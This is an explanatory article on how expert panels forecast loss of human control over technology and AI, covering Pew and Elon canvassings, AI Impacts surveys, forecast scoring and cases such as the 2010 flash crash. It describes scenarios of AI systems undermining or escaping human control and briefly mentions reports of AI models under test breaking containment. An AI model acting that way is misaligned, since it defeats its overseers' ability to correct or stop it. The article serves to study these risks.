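# Will technology outrun human control? How expert panels disagree, and how such forecasts have fared

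## What the experts are asked, and how a forecast can be checked

People lose control of a technology when they can no longer correct, stop or reverse what it does. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried that this might happen with machines, and since at least 2006 researchers have put the question to panels of technologists, futurists and forecasters. Panel members keep disagreeing. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* (2006), 42% of the internet specialists surveyed agreed with a scenario in which technology slips beyond human control by 2020, according to InternetNews' *Internet Visionaries*. More recently, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put it at 60 to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare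 är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some held that nobody knows enough to give a figure. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner write in the foreword that the people closest to the technology cannot agree whether anyone would see a loss of control before it mattered.

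The panelists disagree partly about the facts and partly because they are answering different questions. The disagreement has lasted partly because few of them gave answers that anyone could later check.

### Three meanings of losing control

The most familiar meaning is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems quickly escape human control and people cannot regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers scenarios of this kind, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This could happen only if the systems were able to undermine control and tended to use that ability, and if people deployed them where they had the access to do harm. Experts disagree about all three conditions, so two people who equally fear powerful machines can still give very different odds.

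People could lose control gradually, without any AI rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, which gives them a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need of its citizens' consent, and a firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not. The firms that gain can then spend their money on shaping law and public opinion, which makes the loss of control harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be permanent, and that output might grow quickly throughout. *Why do we need social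 singularity?* (2026), which is critical of such scenarios, also distinguishes AI systems that rapidly seize control from institutions that slowly cease to serve human interests.

In the last sense, losing control means that individuals lose their say in decisions that affect them. Anderson and Rainie (2023), in *The Future of Human Agency*, asked experts whether, by 2035, designers would build smart machines so that people could "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. A bank customer turned down by an algorithm has lost control in this sense, even though the bank can still switch the algorithm off. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, one of the respondents, expected society to ask which humans are in control, rather than whether humans are.

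The same person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, regards the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover as overblown but calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. He therefore answers no on takeover and something close to yes on individuals' say. Henry Potts of University College London similarly told Pew Research Center in 2006 that he did not fear robots taking over the world, but that unwanted effects of distributed control were feasible. He pointed to trading software that had already moved stock markets in ways nobody planned. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, argued both sides in one answer. She wrote that people always have control but often give it up, as when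 an airline agent explains that the computer won't allow something. Because people seem willing to give it up, she could also agree with the scenario.

Survey questions often combine the meanings. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer in its latest round was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI with present methods, described that result to TVW as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". This overstates the result, because someone who thinks extinction nearly impossible but permanent disempowerment fairly likely could have given the same answer.

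Official definitions of loss of control differ. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both AI systems actively undermining human control and people passively ceding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the first in its chapter on loss of control and discusses part of the second under human autonomy.

### Four ways of asking

The cheapest method is an opt-in canvassing, a poll of invited experts whose results can't be generalised to any wider group. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* emailed invitations to a chosen list of technology thinkers, recruited others through the mailing lists of professional bodies, and asked the first recipients to pass the invitation on to colleagues and friends. It received 742 replies. Nobody knows how many people saw an invitation and ignored it, or whether worried people were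 more likely to reply than calm ones. The survey also combined several ideas in each scenario to provoke discussion, and it acknowledged that some respondents agreed with most of a scenario but not all of it. Percentages from a canvassing are therefore weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The written answers are more useful because they show people's reasons and how those reasons vary with their trade.

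A survey of a defined population starts from a list. For its latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, as Portfolio sets out. Because the list is defined, readers know who could have answered, and AI Impacts can repeat the survey to track how opinion changes. Non-response is still a problem, since about nine in ten did not reply. Staff at the frontier AI companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Answers depend heavily on wording too. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the median date moved by 56 years. Even with good sampling, a survey measures only opinion. It can establish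 that the typical researcher says 10%, but it gives no evidence that the typical researcher is good at estimating such things.

Forecasting tournaments are meant to supply that evidence. Participants give numerical probabilities on precisely worded questions, revise them as news comes in, and receive a score when the answers are known. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, used tournaments to identify superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. They think in probabilities, update their estimates, and commit to numbers, according to a conference report from Harvard Kennedy School (2026). In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave much lower odds of catastrophe than domain experts, who have specialist knowledge of the subject but not necessarily a forecasting record. The superforecasters' record doesn't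 settle which group was right, because it comes from questions that are resolved within months or a few years. It is a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one, that the same skill extends to forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

None of these methods explains well why two informed people still disagree. To find out, organisers can bring opponents together, in person or online, to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a participant's view on the matter in dispute. A 2023 project did this with sceptics and worried experts on AI. The groups are necessarily small and hand-picked, so their average means almost nothing. If the participants find a crux that will be resolved within a few years, both sides have agreed in advance on what should change their minds. If they find none, the dispute clearly lies in their expectations about the far future or in how they weigh evidence.

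### What makes a forecast checkable

Tetlock complains that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Such vague forecasts survive because nobody can prove them wrong. He thinks experts have good reason to be vague. According to Harvard Kennedy School, a well-known expert who gives a number can at best tie with lesser-known rivals and may well lose standing.

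To be checkable, a forecast needs a date, a threshold and a rule for resolution, which means settling the question once the outcome is known. (Tetlock also uses "resolution" for a forecaster's ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.) The claim that AI will soon get out of hand is too vague to check. A checkable version might say that by the end of 2030, an AI system will keep running for thirty days on computers whose owners are trying to remove it, and two national cybersecurity agencies will publicly confirm this. This version is precise, but it covers only a small part of the original worry.

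The 2006 scenario had a date, 2020, but neither of the other two parts. In it, automation would cut people "so completely out of some key activities" that dangers and dependencies would follow. The examples were surveillance, security and tracking systems, but the list was open-ended, and there was no measure of how completely people had to be cut out. The scenario also held that nobody would recognise the dangers until it was impossible to reverse them, so a 2020 with no apparent problems would be consistent with it being either right or wrong.

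The answer can depend entirely on the threshold for loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found no agreed definition of the term in the AI literature. Some definitions imply that there is no clear way to regain control, but the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily do so. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists, among other things, an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. On a literal reading, that has already happened, since TVW reports that AI models under test have broken containment and hacked into real companies. Those incidents would not count under a definition that requires control to be beyond recovery.

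Stix and colleagues respond by sorting cases by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does limited harm, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. These categories help more with events than with gradual disempowerment, which they leave out of scope because of its uncertain nature. Gradual disempowerment may also have no particular date on which a forecasting question could be resolved.

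### Scoring, and what a single outcome can show

Once questions have resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Suppose two people forecast an event, one at 90% and one at 60%, and it doesn't happen. The first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second 0.6² = 0.36, so the more confident forecaster's score is more than twice as high. If the event had happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16, and the more confident forecaster would have done better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

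If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, squaring the gap gives an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can influence only the first part, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Overstating the chance to alarm people, or understating it to reassure them, therefore makes the expected score worse.

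Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred different events a 10% chance, about ten of them should occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one outcome cannot refute a forecast of 10%. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported that dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. An official who said 10% also gave a 90% chance that humans would keep control, so if people are still in charge decades from now, that would not show the forecast was wrong.

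The outcome would be only very weak evidence. Suppose an official said 10%, a sceptic said 1%, and an observer found them equally credible. If the event doesn't happen, the observer should shift from 50:50 to about 48:52 in the sceptic's favour. Telling two such people apart takes many separate forecasts. If thirty independent events each had a 10% chance, the probability that none occurred would be about 4%, against 74% if each had a 1% chance. A single outcome can count much more strongly against a forecast of 90%. If that event doesn't happen, the evidence favours someone who said 10% by nine to one. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it.

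For the largest questions, the outcome will not arrive in time, so people have to judge the reasoning. A forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, or from details of the case, such as what the technology can do, who is building it, and what might go wrong and in which order. Detailed stories are persuasive, but they become less likely with each added step, because every step has to come true. A base rate helps guard against getting carried away by such stories, but someone must first decide which past events are of the same kind.

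Much of the dispute over control is about which past cases, if any, are a fair comparison. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University told Pew Research Center in 2006 that heavy automation in the past, of telephone operators for instance, had not led to "dangers and dependencies". The writer Howard Rheingold pointed instead to power grids, which are too complex to control predictably at all times and which periodically fail. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that earlier automation is a guide at all. Older machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to move on to more complex work, they argue, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. A reader who accepts Kraut's comparison should start with a low probability and ask what would raise it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, there is no long run of similar cases to count, so a forecast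 has to rely on the details, which leaves a lot of room for error.

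## The 2006 canvassing on technology beyond human control, and its successors

The canvassings grew out of a history project that Lee Rainie, director of the Pew Internet & American Life Project, proposed to Elon University in North Carolina in 2001. It was modelled on Ithiel de Sola Pool's collection of past expert predictions about the telephone. Janna Quitney Anderson of Elon and her students gathered more than 4,000 predictions about the internet from the early 1990s. According to Pew Research Center, the organisers reasoned that people who had been so thoughtful about the internet then might be just as insightful about the years ahead, though a record of accuracy would have been a stronger reason to consult them. They traced many of these people and in 2004 asked them about the coming decade. The canvassing on loss of control was the second in the series and ran from 30 November 2005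 to 4 April 2006.

### Who took part

Pew Research Center first sent 550 invitations to internet leaders, "both stakeholders and skeptics", but in effect anyone who had the link could answer. People with a personal invitation typed in an identification number, those invited by a friend typed 900, and everyone else typed 999.

More than half of the 742 respondents had been online before 1993, and about a quarter lived outside North America. When asked for their main area of interest, 19% chose research scientist, 12% entrepreneur or business leader, 11% technology developer or administrator, 10% author, editor or journalist, and 9% futurist or consultant. Another 29% chose "other" or gave no answer. AI research was not one of the options, so nobody can tell how many respondents knew much about it.

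### The scenario and the result

Respondents had to accept or reject a scenario with several parts:

- The date was 2020, about 14 years ahead.
- The cause was "intelligent agents", programs that carry out tasks for a user and can adapt to their surroundings, together with "distributed control", the kind of remote automation that already ran power grids and traffic signals.
- These would remove people almost entirely from some key activities.
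- Technology beyond human control would then create dangers and dependencies.
- Nobody would recognise them until it was impossible to reverse them.
- Change would keep accelerating, along what the organisers called a "J-curve".

In this scenario, people lose control gradually as their dependence grows unnoticed, without any machine rebelling. Many respondents pictured something more sudden. Pew Research Center reports that people on both sides compared the scenario to *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*.

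In the result, 42% agreed (roughly 310 people), 54% disagreed (400) and 4% did not respond (30). Someone could be very worried and still disagree. Suppose a respondent gave each of the five claims after the date an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones came true. The whole scenario would then have about a 33% chance, so that person should disagree. Arent Greve of the Norwegian School of Economics and Business Administration, one of the few who offered a number, guessed there was about a 30% chance that such systems would develop, in a less extreme form than the scenario's, and thought some of them might be irreversible. Paul Saffo, director of the Institute for the Future, feared that machines would become intelligent and end up treating people as pets, but he expected this "sometime after 2020", which on a strict reading is a reason to disagree with the scenario.

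Other respondents may have agreed with something milder than the full text. The survey opened with a preview of the scenarios, which described this one as a future where humans "have lost control of many aspects" of technology but did not mention hidden or irreversible dangers. Nobody knows how many respondents had the preview in mind when they answered.

The 42% also looks less remarkable beside the survey's other results. Respondents judged seven scenarios, and agreement ranged only from 42% to 58%. They split 42 to 57 on whether English would displace some other languages, and 56 to 43 on whether a cheap global network would thrive. Elon University's *The 2006 Survey* took the narrow margins as a sign that the internet's complexity makes its future hard to predict. Another possible explanation is that each scenario combined several claims, so most people could find something to accept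 and something to reject. If so, it would be a mistake to read the 42% as an estimate of the danger.

The organisers sometimes read more into the figures than the vote supported. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet*, an overview of the findings, listed the 42% among the survey's major surprises and described these respondents as pessimistic about people's ability to control technology in the future. In the news release, Pew Research Center and Elon described the 54% as saying that autonomous technology would not escape human control by 2020 and "does not raise concern". The vote could not show that, and the written answers include plenty of concern from people who rejected only the date or the word "impossible".

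### Why some expected people to stay in charge

David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected software agents and automated control to be everywhere by 2020, both helpful and a nuisance, but thought society would still be able to regulate them. Fred Baker, who chaired the board of the Internet Society, wrote that no computer will be completely out of control until one can stop people from pulling its power plug.

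Baker's argument works well against a single runaway machine but is much weaker against dependence, because people may be able to switch a system off and yet be unable to bear the consequences. Pekka Nikander of Ericsson Research came close to conceding this. He held that no technical change is irreversible as long as people control the police and other armed forms of power, but that the reversal might take the form of a socioeconomic collapse. Gwynne Kostin, who ran web communications for the US Department of Homeland Security, recalled that during Hurricane Katrina someone proposed a data standard for emergency deployments when there was no electricity or internet access and much of the equipment was under water. She expected non-technical backups to become more important even as people kept forgetting about them.

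Others appealed to experience, as Robert Kraut did with his example of the telephone operators. Thomas Narten of IBM argued that completely automating such activities would remain difficult in practice. He did expect new dangers and dependencies, but only because any far-reaching technology brings them. The programmer Seth Finkelstein called the scenario "the AI bogeyman", which is always about 20 years away. That is a fair complaint about people who keep postponing the date, but it doesn't show that the event will never happen. A forecaster who predicts every year that nothing will happen can be right many times and still be badly wrong when it does.

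Several respondents expected worry about the scenario to protect people from it. Kerry Kelley of Snapnames.com thought that the question being asked at all suggested the scenario would not come true, because the people who write the internet's standards had enough healthy paranoia. If so, the warning would be self-defeating, since it would prompt people to prevent what it describes. Sean Mead, an internet consultant, compared the process to an immune response, in which early damage leads people to install safeguards against lasting damage. Glenn Ricart, a trustee of the Internet Society, accepted that some unintended consequences might kill people but did not believe they would be irreversible.

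Mead's immune response can work only if the early damage is visible and survivable. In the scenario, nobody would notice the damage until it was too late, so Mead was disputing that assumption.

### Why others expected control to slip

Robert Shaw, a policy adviser at the International Telecommunication Union, thought people already understood little about how complex networks behave or how far a failure might spread, and that the science of such dependencies was growing more slowly than the desire to use the technology. Howard Rheingold made a similar point about power grids, and expected computer-controlled processes to become far more complex and interconnected over the following 15 years. If both were right, the gap between what people operate and what they understand would widen even if every engineer did good work. But engineers can end a blackout by restoring the power, so the grid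 is strong evidence that people can't always predict complex systems and weaker evidence that they can't recover from a failure.

Henry Potts and an anonymous respondent both cited automated trading but drew opposite conclusions from it. In the answers that Elon University published, the anonymous respondent mentioned trading programs that had caused sharp falls in the market and medical systems that had given patients lethal doses. The respondent said that in both cases people had eventually found the fault or reined the system in, and predicted that the future would be no more dire than the present. Potts and the respondent agree that people temporarily lost control, but they disagree about whether a loss that people later correct is a warning or a reassurance. The scenario didn't address this disagreement because it covered only losses that can't be reversed.

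Leigh Estabrook's argument about people who give control away does not depend on any technical failure. In her airline example, someone had decided to program the computer so that staff could not override it. She added that legislators and judges had increasingly allowed surveillance and tracking systems that she considered dangerous. Clark's and Baker's replies did not answer this argument, because a regulator who could intervene may prefer not to, and people do not turn off technology they find convenient. Robin Lane, a philosopher in Brazil, thought the wish to escape tedious work was inherent in people and led to greater dependence on technology.

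The strongest doubts about the designers came from inside their own industry. Elle Tracy, a consultant, wrote that she could agree with the scenario only because of her first-hand experience in technology. She thought programmers were so proud of their code that they put testing and practical checks second.

Many of the worried respondents were worried about other people rather than the technology itself. Marc Rotenberg, then head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warned that "we are constructing architectures of surveillance over which we will lose control". An anonymous respondent expected corporations and governments to keep very firm control of the technology, and thought the problem would be that nobody held them to account. Another described a sister's struggle to correct her birthday after US government computers had recorded it as 31 June. She lost her say over her own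 record, which is a real harm, but nobody lost control of a machine, and Baker could accept all of this without changing his answer.

### Engineers and sociologists

According to Pew Research Center, Anderson and Rainie noticed that many engineers and computer scientists disagreed with the scenario, while many sociologists, government workers and network policy makers thought parts of it deserved serious discussion. They gave no figures for each profession, and the survey's categories don't separate engineers from sociologists, so readers can't tell from the published breakdown whether the difference was large or small.

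If the pattern is real, Rainie's own comments cast doubt on the obvious explanation, which is that engineers know more about machines and see that the fear is exaggerated. He told InternetNews that "some of the most pessimistic people are some of the most accomplished technologists", though the article doesn't name any, and the technologist it quotes next, Anthony Rutkowski of VeriSign, thought that calling autonomous technology a problem was "fairly clueless". Engineering knowledge also covers only part of the scenario, since it helps in judging whether a system has an off switch but much less in judging whether a bank or a ministry would ever use it.

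Rainie had expected engineers to show some bias toward the industry that pays them. He said he did not find it, although he offered only his impression of the answers. Tracy's remark about pride fits the suspicion of bias a little better, since people can overrate their own work without thinking about money.

The wording explains more, since many of the engineers who disagreed objected to the phrase "impossible to reverse". Elon University repeatedly quotes anonymous respondents who accepted the trend, the dangers or the dependencies and rejected only the irreversibility. One complained that the word "impossible" biased the question, since nothing is impossible. Engineers are used to specifications in which a single false clause makes the whole thing false. A sociologist may read the same text as a description of a tendency and ask whether it is broadly right, so the two could expect the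 same future and vote differently.

They may also have meant different things by "technology". Someone who designs networks thinks of equipment and code, which people can patch or unplug, while someone who studies institutions also includes the organisation that bought the equipment, the staff who no longer know how to work without it and the law that requires it. One anonymous respondent wrote that technology is never outside human control, then added that this depends on what one means by control.

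The wording and the difference in meaning together probably explain much of the pattern, though this is a judgement from selected quotations and nobody has tested it. Asking about each part of the scenario separately would have been a simple test. If engineers and sociologists had agreed on what had to be reversed but still disagreed about whether it could be reversed, their dispute would have been about facts.

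### The 2022 question

Anderson and Rainie invited thousands of experts to the fifteenth canvassing in the series between 29 June and 8 August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and published the results in 2023. This time the subject was how much say individuals would have over the decisions that affect them. Any loss of that say would be gradual. Respondents read in the introduction that people were handing some decisions to digital tools. They also read that some observers feared people would hand over nearly everything, including decisions about life and death, while others expected better design to keep people in charge.

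Of the 540 respondents, 56% said designers would not give people easy control over most of their technology-aided decisions by 2035, and 44% said they would.

Anderson and Rainie found three main reasons among the pessimists. The first was that the companies and governments that run the dominant systems have little incentive to give users more control. Christopher Savage, a lawyer in Washington, accepted that a good AI system could help people decide in their own interest, but expected most systems to come from organisations that want to steer people. The second was convenience. Paul Jones of the University of North Carolina pointed out that people can override a search engine's default settings but mostly don't. Heather Roff of the Brookings Institution cited human-factors research finding that people grow lazy about monitoring automated systems and trust them too much. The third was that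 AI is too complex, costly and fast-changing for ordinary users to direct, and sometimes too opaque even for its creators.

Optimists expected society to adapt through regulation, better design and greater digital literacy, as they believed it always had. Rotenberg, by then at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that there would be laws on human oversight and that systems that failed to meet them would be shut down. Others trusted the market, because firms need trust to keep their customers. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, thought developers knew the limits of their systems and would use AI to support the most consequential decisions rather than make them.

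The two sides make opposite predictions about the same companies, and the argument about convenience bears on both. Competition protects users' control only if enough users notice when they lose it and care enough to switch. If Jones and Roff are right about how people behave, the optimists' market argument is much weaker, and regulation would have to protect users' control instead. The disagreement largely depends on this question, which researchers could test by offering people two versions of a product, one of which gives them more control but takes some effort, and seeing which they keep using.

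Stephen Downes of the National Research Council of Canada pointed out in his reply that the question has several readings. It could be about whether anyone will build such technology at all, or about whether most technology will be like that. The word "easily" makes the condition stricter, since someone may expect people to have control in 2035 but only with effort. The reasons people gave also don't always match their answers. Jones argued that search engines offer control that people ignore, which is compatible with a yes to a question about design. Among those who answered yes, one of the most common themes was that the future will bring both more control and less.

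A yes answer might not be a forecast. In one summary of the results, on Elon's website, Anderson and Rainie describe the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that designers will leave users in control. Only expectations can be scored for accuracy, and the published split does not separate them from hopes.

The latest canvassing in the series drew 386 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. The main worry was that people would gradually hand over their judgement and choices. Estabrook had described much the same process twenty years earlier. Unlike the 2006 scenario, this can happen without any hidden danger, because people can give up control knowingly, one convenient step at a time. Whether this counts as losing control depends on whether they could still take back what they gave away.

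### Why 42% and 56% do not form a trend

The questions in 2006 and 2022 were about different things, as the table shows, so the results don't establish that experts grew more worried. Excluding the 4% who did not respond in 2006, 44% were on the worried side and 56% on the reassured side. By 2022 these shares had reversed. The table also includes a 2018 canvassing, described in Elon University's *Elon's Imagining the Internet Center & Pew Research Center release new study*.

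| Canvassing | Responses | What respondents judged | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 742 | By 2020, technology beyond human control creates dangers that nobody recognises until they are irreversible | 42% agreed, 54% disagreed, 4% did not respond |
| 2018 | 979 | By 2030, advancing AI leaves most people mostly better off | 63% yes, 37% no |
| 2022 | 540 | By 2035, designers let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives | 44% yes, 56% no |

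Someone could have disagreed in 2006 and answered no in 2022 without changing their mind, because the first answer means only that irreversible dangers will not arise by 2020, and the second that most products will not give their users easy control by 2035. The 2018 result is another reason not to treat one question as a measure of another. Most respondents were optimistic about people's lives overall, yet experts on both sides worried that people were losing control over their lives as digital systems made more of the decisions.

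Two people whom Anderson and Rainie quote in both years seem to have moved in opposite directions. In 2006 Rotenberg called autonomous technology the greatest single challenge of the early century, and in 2022 he expected the law to tame AI. Alejandro Pisanty, a longtime leader in the Internet Society, joked in 2006 about putting hydraulic steering back into aeroplanes. In 2022 he expected companies and governments to decide how the technology develops and to leave citizens very little influence. Pisanty need not have changed his mind, since he could have worried about powerful institutions in 2006 while dismissing the idea of runaway machines. Rotenberg may have become more hopeful, or he may have been answering a question about a problem that laws can fix.

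The respondents were also mostly different people. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) explain in *Digital Life 2020 Looking Back Looking Forward* that each canvassing drew on a different group, with some regular participants and some who took part only once. Because the respondents were volunteers, the rise from 42% to 56% could reflect who chose to reply. Suppose exactly 42% of the people invited were worried both times, and in 2022 the worried ones were 1.75 times as likely to reply as the others. They would make up 56% of the replies without anyone's opinion having changed. Sample size doesn't solve this problem, because the rise would be about five times its standard error, and far too large to put down to chance, only if both groups had been random samples from one population answering the same question.

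Experts may have become more worried over those 16 years. To find out, the organisers would have needed to ask the same defined group the same question each time. The repeated surveys of AI researchers come closer to doing this.

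## How the canvassings' forecasts for 2020 turned out

Four of the canvassings asked about life in 2020, so at the end of that year the organisers could compare the answers with what had happened. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) picked eight topics from the 33 scenarios in those canvassings and interviewed nine of the original respondents. One topic, virtual and augmented reality, covers two scenarios, which the table lists separately.

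| Scenario for 2020 | Asked in | Experts' answers | What the review found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has made people more intelligent | 2009–10 | 81% agreed, 16% chose the opposite | Evidence on both sides |
| Institutions are much more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed, 26% expected them to keep their old ways | Mixed |
| A perfected network gives anyone, anywhere mobile access at extremely low cost | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Wide coverage, but large gaps in use and price |
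| Virtual reality makes most people in advanced communities more productive and leaves many addicted | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Not as experts expected |
| Most well-equipped users spend part of the day in augmented or virtual worlds | 2007–08 | 55% agreed | Not yet |
| Work and personal time merge, and people are better off for it | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | "Indisputably true", except for some details |
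| The internet has made people significantly more tolerant | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | Growing worry about polarisation and hate online |
| Western technology firms pay a price if they help regimes to silence protesters | 2011 | 51% agreed, 34% chose the opposite | Neither came true |
| English displaces some other languages | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | The doubters were "somewhat accurate" |

The review opens with the claim that many of the forecasts were accurate, but its findings are less favourable. If every part of a scenario has to come true, the majority was right about three of the nine (English, tolerance and working time) and wrong about four. The other two, on intelligence and institutions, are too vague to settle. Someone who rejected all nine scenarios would have been right about six. If mobile access counts as a success, that person would have been right about five and the majority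 about four. Rejecting a scenario with several parts was usually the safer answer, which should limit any credit given to the 54% who rejected the one about losing control.

Even the clearest success, the scenario about working time, was judged generously. It held that the change would be good for people, which the review did not test. The strongest evidence for the scenario was that COVID-19 had driven many Americans to work from home, though Vogels and colleagues note that the boundary between work and personal time was already fading before the pandemic.

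### Technical and social forecasts

The technical side of the panel's forecast for mobile access mostly came true. By 2020, about 93% of the world's people had 3G coverage or better. But only 53.6% used the internet in 2019, and a gigabyte of mobile data averaged $75.20 in Zimbabwe, compared with $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Governments also shut down the internet 213 times in 2019. Several doubters were largely right when they argued in 2006 that profit and politics would hold access back.

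The review left out three other technical forecasts that did better still. *The Future of the Internet III* (Anderson and Rainie, 2008) reports that in the 2007–08 canvassing, 77% of the experts expected mobile devices to be most people's main way of going online, 64% expected talking and touch to become common ways of using a computer, and 78% expected the internet to keep its original architecture. All three forecasts now look sound, so leaving them out makes the experts' technical record look worse than it was.

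The forecast about virtual reality was also technical, and it failed. Susan Mernit, a former America Online executive, had doubted in 2007–08 that virtual reality would reach the mainstream so soon. David Clark, whom the organisers interviewed about languages, recalled that engineers could send video over the internet in the mid-1980s but had to wait decades for networks with enough capacity. Experts seem to have been fairly good at predicting what engineers could build, and worse at predicting when most people would use it or be able to afford it.

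Graders can also be too generous to individual forecasters. The review credits Louis Nauges, a French technology executive, with anticipating mobile connectivity well, and he called his own predictions reasonably accurate. But he had also predicted that most mobile networks would provide at least a gigabit per second everywhere, and that phones would have no installed applications. In 2020, typical 4G speeds were far lower, and people still had many apps installed on their phones.

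The social forecasts are harder to grade. The two forecasts with the largest majorities in the table, 81% and 72%, concern social effects, and neither clearly came true. According to the review, intelligence has no standard definition, and a 2019 overview of research found signs of harm to attention but also some support for the view that the internet helps people go beyond what they already know. The writer Nicholas Carr, whose essay "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" prompted the question, believes later studies support him. The evidence on institutions is also mixed. Governments had become more responsive in most countries by 2019, but most Americans doubted that their elected officials were responsive.

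Those who doubted the scenario about tolerance look more accurate, although the review never checked violence, sectarian strife or hate crimes, the measures the scenario had named. It relied instead on the number of active hate groups in the United States (over 1,000 in early 2019) and on research into how YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to more extreme content. Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had predicted polarisation, said events had still "greatly surprised" her. She also thought tolerance of some once-fringe groups had grown, citing the rapid acceptance of gay marriage.

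Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, who had argued against Carr, admitted to the larger mistake of having "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He called this a notable failing of foresight work in general. He explained that futurists had thought of the internet as a technology of the mind and had equated the mind with intelligence, so they expected people to use it mainly to find information. It turned out to matter more as a place where people interact, and social media proved very good at making them angry.

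Some experts had foreseen part of this. Jim Horning, a security scientist, told Anderson and Rainie in the 2007–08 canvassing that online enclaves would make the world more fragmented and less tolerant. But even a panel that answers every question well can miss the most important development if nobody asks about it. When the organisers asked two years later about the internet's effect on people's minds, their question was about intelligence.

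### Two losses of control that officials investigated

Vogels and colleagues mention that the 2005–06 canvassing asked about control over technology, but they do not assess the answers. The scenario described a gradual loss of control through hidden, irreversible dangers. Two cases from before the end of 2020 resemble parts of it, though both were sudden losses of control over a single system. Official investigators documented both cases in detail.

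The first was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then recovered much of the loss the same afternoon. Staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their final account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they concluded that the trigger was one large sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. Rather than manage the sale personally or hand it to a broker, the trader chose a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a program sells faster when trading gets busier, even if the cause is panic.

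Other participants withdrew, buyers became scarce, and some securities traded at absurd prices, as Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* outlines. Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the contract stopped falling at that moment, while shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. The company had an interest in praising its own system, but staff slides from the SEC and CFTC (2010) also show the rebound starting at the pause.

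The second case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the aircraft had larger engines than its predecessors, which made it unstable in some critical situations, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

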